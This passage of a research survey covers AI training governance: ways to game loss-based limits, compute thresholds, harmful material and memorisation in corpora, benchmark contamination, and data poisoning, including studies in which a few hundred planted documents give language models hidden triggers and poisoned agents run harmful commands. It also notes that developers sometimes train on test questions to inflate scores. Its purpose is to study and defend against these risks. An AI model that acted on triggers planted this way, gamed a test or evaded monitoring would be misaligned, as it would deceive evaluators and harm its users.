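Ivanov also argues that companies could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning could then restore the finished model's performance. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so nobody would punish the company for a high one. Making a capability score look worse would require a weaker product or a lie that an auditor might catch. His extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z,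 which could be very capable but would have an infinite loss on ordinary text.

Kaplan also objects that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies could take a smaller base model and give it much more reinforcement learning, or move next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and heavy reinforcement learning magnifies the effect of a faulty scorer in any of them. Kaplan considers more pretraining safer, citing preliminary audits in which Anthropic's models built on stronger base models misbehaved less. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

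OpenAI worries more about stronger base models, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback but replies that the monitoring models will also improve. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and the answer may change as training methods change.

These objections count against relying on loss alone, and Pachocki had already proposed combining it with other measurements. Ivanov's estimate suggests that freezing the loss would, by itself, at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open models apply to the leading companies. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably respond to such a limit by working harder on reinforcement learning.

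Anthropic proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model, including its capability score, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to accept independent evaluators inside their companies, who could test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new model for research on AI capabilities.

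A limit shared by several companies would also need common test text. An outside body could keep a secret collection of new text on many subjects and measure loss per character, which would remove the effect of different tokenisers. It would still have to detect attempts by companies to raise the loss.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models and trigger safety duties. Based on McCandlish's statement, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

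Anthropic could still be subject to the laws. "Most" allows for some models above the threshold, and a law that imposes duties on developers could apply to a company with only one such model. The total also depends on whether a law counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation along with pretraining. But the statement shows that a model can be at the frontier without reaching the threshold.

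Better data and algorithms cause the mismatch. At the 1.57-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 2.6 × 10^25 in 2026. Kaplan expects this to continue. He thinks a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. At the same rate of improvement, efficiency gains would cancel that tenfold reduction in about five years, or in about two if efficiency tripled every year. The lower threshold would also cover models no longer near the frontier, such as GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 operations), but miss efficient models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.8 × 10^24).

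Compute still matters for forecasts and regulation. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A regulator that counts only the final training run would miss much of this compute. A company's total computing power may be a better predictor of its ability to produce the next frontier model, although it doesn't measure how capable any particular model is.

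## Harmful, private and planted material in large corpora

Nobody can read a corpus of billions of documents, so developers rely on programs to clean it. These programs miss some hateful and illegal material, private details, questions from tests that developers later give the model, and documents that somebody planted to change its behaviour. If one document in a million is bad, a corpus of 10 million documents has ten bad ones and a corpus of 10 billion has 10,000. For some harms, the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the corpus. An abuse image is illegal to distribute however large the dataset around it, and a few hundred planted documents can be enough to change a model.

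### Hateful captions

Much of the public evidence comes from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for training image models. Each entry contains a picture's caption and web address, both taken from Common Crawl. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M (400 million entries) with LAION-2B-en (about 2 billion). The study ran a hate-speech classifier on a sample of captions from each and counted those scoring above 0.5 for hateful, targeted or aggressive speech.

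| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Share flagged (95% interval) | 0.298% (0.292% to 0.304%) | 0.344% (0.341% to 0.347%) |
| Estimated number in the whole dataset | 1.2 million | 7.9 to 8.6 million |

The paper reports that the share of flagged captions rose by 12%, a cautious figure that compares the lower end of one interval with the upper end of the other. The central estimates differ by 15%. The number of flagged captions grew nearly sevenfold, mainly because the dataset had grown.

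The higher share may have causes other than size. LAION keeps a picture and its caption only if a model's score for how well they match reaches a threshold, which LAION lowered from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suggest that this change, or a move into worse parts of Common Crawl, could be responsible. If the looser filter is responsible, a developer could avoid the increase by keeping the filter strict, but would then collect less data.

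The rates are also uncertain because the classifier may make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless captions, those mistakes alone would produce the rate found in LAION-400M. The difference between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, provided the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both. Birhane and colleagues ask others to repeat the comparison with different classifiers.

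They also found that LAION's own safety filter misses harmful captions because it checks only the pictures. Of the entries it rated safe, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, and some inoffensive pictures had captions about sexual violence against women. Checking both the picture and the text would catch more of these entries.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites evidence that moving from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B doubled the gender skew of OpenCLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text, and significantly increased their race skew. This comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of LAION-2B's looser filter either.

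### Illegal images

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, included links to child sexual abuse images. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly compared image fingerprints with databases of known abuse images, so they did not have to view the pictures. They found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

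Until then, many researchers had thought image generators could produce such material only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, as Fortune (2023) reported. The discovery meant that some models had also trained on real abuse images.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It then cleaned the data with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, along with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so a random check of a million links would have had a 68% chance of finding none. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. In August 2024 it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links.

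LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that child-protection organisations already knew about, since unreported images have no fingerprint to match. LAION had filtered the original dataset for abuse images before releasing it, and now accepts that filters alone are unreliable. It advises anyone who collects web data to also check it against lists of known fingerprints.

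Removing illegal links from the original dataset does not remove them from copies people already have. LAION suggests that people with the old dataset compare it with the new one and delete everything missing from the new version. The difference contains tens of millions of harmless links, so publishing it does not reveal which ones are illegal. Thiel praised the clean-up, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

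Models already trained on the images are harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing them where feasible. The AI company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

### How much a model memorises

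A language model can store some passages of its training corpus word for word, and these may include private details or copyrighted work. It can't store the whole corpus, because the text takes up far more space than the model. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens take up roughly 144 terabytes as text, about 300 times as much as its 235 billion parameters at two bytes each.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the corpus, and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text. Each relationship was log-linear, so every tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length adds about the same amount of memorisation. They expected the problem to get worse as models grew unless developers acted. Deduplication helps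 because it reduces the number of copies.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) studied small models and found that memorisation fell with more training data and rose with model size. When developers enlarge both the model and the corpus, the amount of memorisation depends on which effect is stronger and on how often a particular text occurs.

Averages can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

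probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability of the next correct token. Even if every p were 90%, the product would be only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts on average.

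| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of a Harry Potter book, the model reproduced all 304 pages almost exactly.

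As a check, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. This is strong evidence that the high probabilities come from memorisation rather than skill at guessing.

Newer Llama models generally memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained them on more text. So a larger corpus does not always prevent a model from memorising a work in it. Popular books are especially likely to be memorised, probably because other pages quote them. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short passages from one book. They were famous quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

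Commercial chatbots have safeguards against repeating long copyrighted texts, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. In the best run for each, they recovered between 4% and 96% of the same Harry Potter book. Two of the chatbots returned at least 70% of it even though the researchers did not try to get around their safeguards. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers told the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

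### Memory or good guessing

A model can also produce a short passage correctly because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing text from a model's training data with similar text the model had not seen. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens in 7.5% of cases for training text and 1.8% for unseen text. About 24% of its apparent successes on training text were therefore probably good guesses.

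This comparison bears on a dispute over how much memorized text a model can reproduce after fine-tuning, a short round of further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports experiments on three leading models and 81 copyrighted books. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, some appeared to reproduce 85% to 90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data.

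*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The method counted matches as short as five words, while the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also combined the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and the summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording. The original study had no comparison with books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85% to 90% reflects memorisation. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine memorisation.

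Matched comparisons can also detect memorised text that is very hard to extract. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen passages such low probabilities that a passage with a probability of 10^−21 can exceed the threshold and count as memorised. No user could obtain that passage by asking repeatedly. Whether a model has stored a text may matter in a copyright case, but the practical risk of a leak depends on how easily someone can retrieve it.

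Tests for memorised private information often need to be shorter than 50 tokens. A phone number is much shorter, but the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in 10 billion, so a correct number is better evidence of memorisation than ten words of a common phrase. Models are less likely to memorise a number that appears on a single page than one that many sites have copied. Recent measurements have concentrated on books because of the copyright lawsuits, so there is less evidence about how often current models reveal personal details.

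### Leaked test questions

Memorisation also makes test scores less reliable when the training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A crawler may collect the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Example conversations collected for post-training may include similar questions, and some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their scores. The more of the web a developer collects, the more likely the corpus is to include such material.

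*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect directly. The researchers further trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of examples. One set included every question from six tests, repeated three times. The table shows some of the scores.

| Further training | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
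| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7% | 34.0% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the test questions | 40.0% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 61.2% |

The leaked questions raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half the gain from using 80 times as many clean examples. The score on AIME 2025 nearly doubled, but the score on AMC 2023 did not change. The model still got almost half the questions wrong after training on all of them three times, so a score well below 100% does not rule out contamination. The effect could be much smaller in pretraining, where test questions are a tiny part of the corpus.

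If a fraction c of the questions has leaked, and the model answers a share m of those correctly and a share a of the others, then

reported score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the test questions it has not seen and 90% of those that leaked into its training data. If a fifth of the questions leaked, it scores 66%. It could rank above a slightly better model that had not seen the leaked questions.

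Contamination can bias safety evaluations in either direction. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If prompts from a test of harmful requests leak together with model refusals, the model may learn to refuse those prompts while still answering similar ones, which makes it look safer than it is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that for an old and widely copied test, most of the information useful for governance comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked, which the average score hides.

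### Detecting contamination

A developer can search its corpus for wording shared with test questions, as Marin did, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually don't have the corpus, so they have to look in the model's answers for signs that it was trained on the questions.

| Check | Sign of contamination | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question | The model fills in the exact wording | Works only for some tests |
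| Compare questions from before and after the end of the training data | The score drops on newer questions | Newer questions may be harder |
| Delete, reword or add noise to parts of the questions | The model does better than the remaining information should allow | Some questions are easy to guess |

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, reports that some commercial models have done suspiciously well on the first check. Most questions have many plausible wrong answers, so a model is unlikely to produce the exact one used in a test unless it has seen that test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) applied the third check to several models and found widespread suspicious gains of varying size. This suggests that two models with similar scores may not deserve the same confidence.

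None of these checks can prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no detection method was consistently reliable for every type of contamination, stage of training and level of access to the model. Preventing contamination works better than trying to detect it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of LiveBench, a test that often replaces its questions, so that many are too new to be in the training data. Evaluators can also keep questions secret, but they then have to trust everyone who handles the questions, including the companies that run the models.

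### Planted documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in training data to teach a model a chosen behaviour. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they do not include the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, often 0.1%, which would make large corpora hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

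The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

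The next table compares the two assumptions, using the average of 1,680 tokens per planted document. The last row extrapolates to a corpus the size of FineWeb.

| Training tokens | Documents needed at a constant 0.1% | Documents needed if the number is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |
| 15 trillion | about 9 million | 250 |

Only a very well-resourced attacker could get 9 million documents into a corpus, but many people could write 250. A larger corpus also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents. If the number of planted documents an attack needs stays constant as the corpus grows, developers can't rely on clean text to dilute the attack.

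A possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

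The result is strong for simple behaviours in models of this size. The largest models of 2026 have many more parameters, and smaller ones often train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, far more than the 10 to 40 in the experiments. The researchers also did not put the pretrained models through realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

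### Later tests

A document planted on the web may not reach a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text would reach a model if outsiders added it to other people's pages as comments. They inserted the text into saved copies of pages rather than live sites, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3.

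chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try from three figures: the share of pages that have comments, the share of comments that survive text extraction, and the share of the remaining pages that pass the filters. They calculate that getting 250 documents into the corpus would take between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automation. But their comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

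Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The base models learned the preference at every size. After clean instruction training, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, but the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer, using clean post-training data and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the finished agent ran a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

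| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Trigger that occurs in ordinary work | Unusual trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the numbers look high. A rate of 92.7% could mean that as few as 8% of single attempts succeeded. Even 8% is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger every day. The poisoned agents scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, and they almost never ran the command when the trigger was absent.

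The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite trends. They examined different behaviours and used different post-training. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so the smaller models saw more text per parameter, while Graf and colleagues increased the text in proportion to model size. These experiments can't settle whether a leading model would be more vulnerable than a small one.

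They also don't show that 250 documents are enough for complex behaviours. In Hu's main experiments, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the unusual trigger, the largest agent ran the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single training run. The claim that a constant number of documents is enough is well supported for making a base model produce gibberish, but an attacker who wants a finished agent to take a harmful action reliably may need far more.

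### Defences against poisoning

Developers can prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. Filters help too, but they have to find almost every planted document. If a filter removes 90% of them, an attacker has to plant ten times as many to get the same number through, which may still be feasible. Hu and colleagues warn that planted documents can look like ordinary technical writing, with no strange words or formatting for a filter to detect.

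Rewriting pages with a model protects better against some attacks than others. In Graf's tests, it removed the planted signal from attacks that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived, because a good rephrasing keeps the original page's claims, whether true or false.

Datasets that consist of links are open to a different attack, in which somebody replaces the picture at an address after the dataset is published. LAION computed fingerprints of its pictures in early 2023 so that users could detect such changes. A year later, it used the same fingerprints to find the links to abuse images.

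Other defences act during or after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reduce the influence of suspicious examples during training, and others that use a small set of clean data to detect or repair a poisoned model. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), many defences have practical drawbacks. Resetting some parameters can remove useful abilities, and checking every input or output slows the model. Some methods work only if the developer already knows which behaviour the attacker wanted.

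An outside auditor may have only the finished model, without its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides deliberately poisoned models for testing whether an auditor can find a backdoor under those conditions. Some of these models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to talk into breaking their rules, which could alert an auditor. Hu's agents showed no such signs in tests of their abilities, so an auditor can't count on seeing them.

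For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the model can do. Software can restrict an agent's access to files and networks, block commands that are not on an approved list, and ask a person to confirm risky commands. These limits can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows about the trigger. They offer little protection against a chatbot that recommends one company's product or repeats a planted falsehood, because the harm is in the answer itself.

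## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Some text is dangerous because it is accurate. Papers on how viruses spread help vaccine researchers, but could also help someone build a weapon. Safety filtering removes such material from a corpus so the model never learns from it.

Developers more often deal with dangerous knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers on questions and answers. Both methods leave the knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers and train the refusals away. Unlearning is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, but a little fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back.

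### How a safety filter works

The developer defines the hazard, usually by collecting examples of dangerous text and of harmless text on related subjects. A quick keyword search then flags suspicious documents, and a classifier checks them. The developer removes the documents the classifier identifies as dangerous, or hides only the dangerous words, and trains a model on the rest. The developer then compares this model with one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text to see how the filter affected dangerous and ordinary knowledge.

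In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe these steps for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive subjects. They flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the 410 million web documents in their corpus. They also trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. In the data for the final stage of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Running both steps on the whole corpus took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

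The list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but it can still make many errors in a large corpus. If one document in a thousand were hazardous, the list would miss about 8,000 of the 410,000 hazardous documents, and 99% of the 34.5 million documents it flagged would be harmless. The classifier can restore harmless documents, but it can't correct the list's misses because it only checks documents the list flagged.

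### Results for biological hazards

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test that uses fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. The table gives results for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones.

| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
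|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the hazard questions. The filtered models scored close to that when they could not compare the possible answers, and higher when they could. Clues in the wording may explain part of the difference. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers had dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

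The filters did little or no harm to general ability. The small differences between the averages mean little, since scores on one reading test varied by almost seven points among the filtered models.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biological text, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

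This protection depends on the attacker lacking suitable text. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $150 even at $4 an hour per chip, so an attacker who already has the text needs little else. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing knowledge alone explains the filtered models' resistance.

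### Filters at AI companies

Anthropic tested a filter that removes text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model trained on filtered data answered 30.8% of hazard questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien's keyword filter removed 42% of its model's advantage on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these weapons to begin with, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter removed.

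The team also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. On machine-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions identified harmful text slightly better than a much smaller classifier trained on examples. But when the team used Claude to double-check the small classifier's flags, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The likely reason is that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

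Anthropic later decided that filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about these weapons had a small effect, and the company expected that a filter broad enough to work would make its models much less useful for science.

Other companies do use safety filters but say little about them. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The filter described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers sexual content and personal data, and its developers plan to add detection of individual harms later.

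### Filtering tokens instead of documents

An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about food poisoning. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove only that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Because models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons to test, the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep the rest of biology.

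The researchers needed a label for every token, and labelling them by hand would have taken far too long, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 patterns related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. To cover whole phrases, they extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

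Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. In masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces these tokens, so the model can't read them either. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. After token removal, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000 figure appears to be an extrapolation. The largest filtered models also did about as badly as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, which is more direct evidence that they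 lacked the knowledge.

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think refusal is easy to learn after token filtering because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

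### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters miss some documents, and a developer who relies on them has to train two models to offer one to the public and another to virologists. The developer can instead confine what a model learns about the dangerous subject to a small set of parameters and delete them afterwards.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. Training on text labelled as biology adjusted only those parameters. For text that was clearly about something else, the researchers switched off the reserved parameters so that the model learned to work without them. Training on unlabelled text could adjust all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

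The method still works when some biology text is unlabelled because, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, that text mostly adjusts them too. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It needed about 6% more compute to reach a given level of general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module in every layer of the model. With four such subjects, a layer computes

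output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In their main experiment, with 800 million parameters, text on virology always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the general parameters only half the time. One training run gives 16 combinations of modules, while filtering would require a separate model for each.

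Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate. When half the text had no labels, the model with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering, which treated unlabelled text as harmless, produced a model that did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Even the model with its modules off kept a lot of ability, although some of it was general skill with language that no method should remove.

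Several of these studies measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge. The table compares their results with those for RMU, a widely used unlearning method.

| Study | Method | Fine-tuning text needed, as a multiple of RMU's |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| | Masking tokens | 3 |
| | Removing tokens | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Filtering biology articles | 6.5 |
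| | Also filtering medicine, chemistry and environment | 7.1 |
| | Removable parameters | 7.1 |

Document filtering's advantage over unlearning ranges from 1.5-fold here to more than tenfold in O'Brien's comparison with circuit breaking. The studies used different subjects, models and attacks, so a developer can't assume that O'Brien's result holds for another hazard.

Training can also make a model more resistant to relearning removed knowledge than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made models worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved with model size.

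These methods work best when applied from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move dangerous knowledge in an already trained model into removable parts. Controlling which parameters new text could adjust was not enough, because the general parameters already held much of the knowledge. The method needed extra steps to remove it from them, and a final clean-up for what remained.

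Anthropic has not used removable modules in any Claude model and may never do so, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Nobody has yet shown how well the separation lasts when developers train such a model to follow instructions.

### Filtering DNA

Safety filtering has been less successful in models of biological sequences. Evo 2 learns to predict DNA much as a language model learns to predict text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. At first, the model did badly on these viruses, as the developers intended.

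Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, the model could predict the genomes of closely related species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. More distant relatives were much harder to predict, and in one case long fine-tuning did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

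The researchers also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations. About 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from almost zero to a weak level, close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Even without fine-tuning, a simple formula fitted to Evo 2's internal activity did about as well as the unfiltered model. Evo 2 had probably learned, from other organisms, general rules of biology that also apply to viruses.

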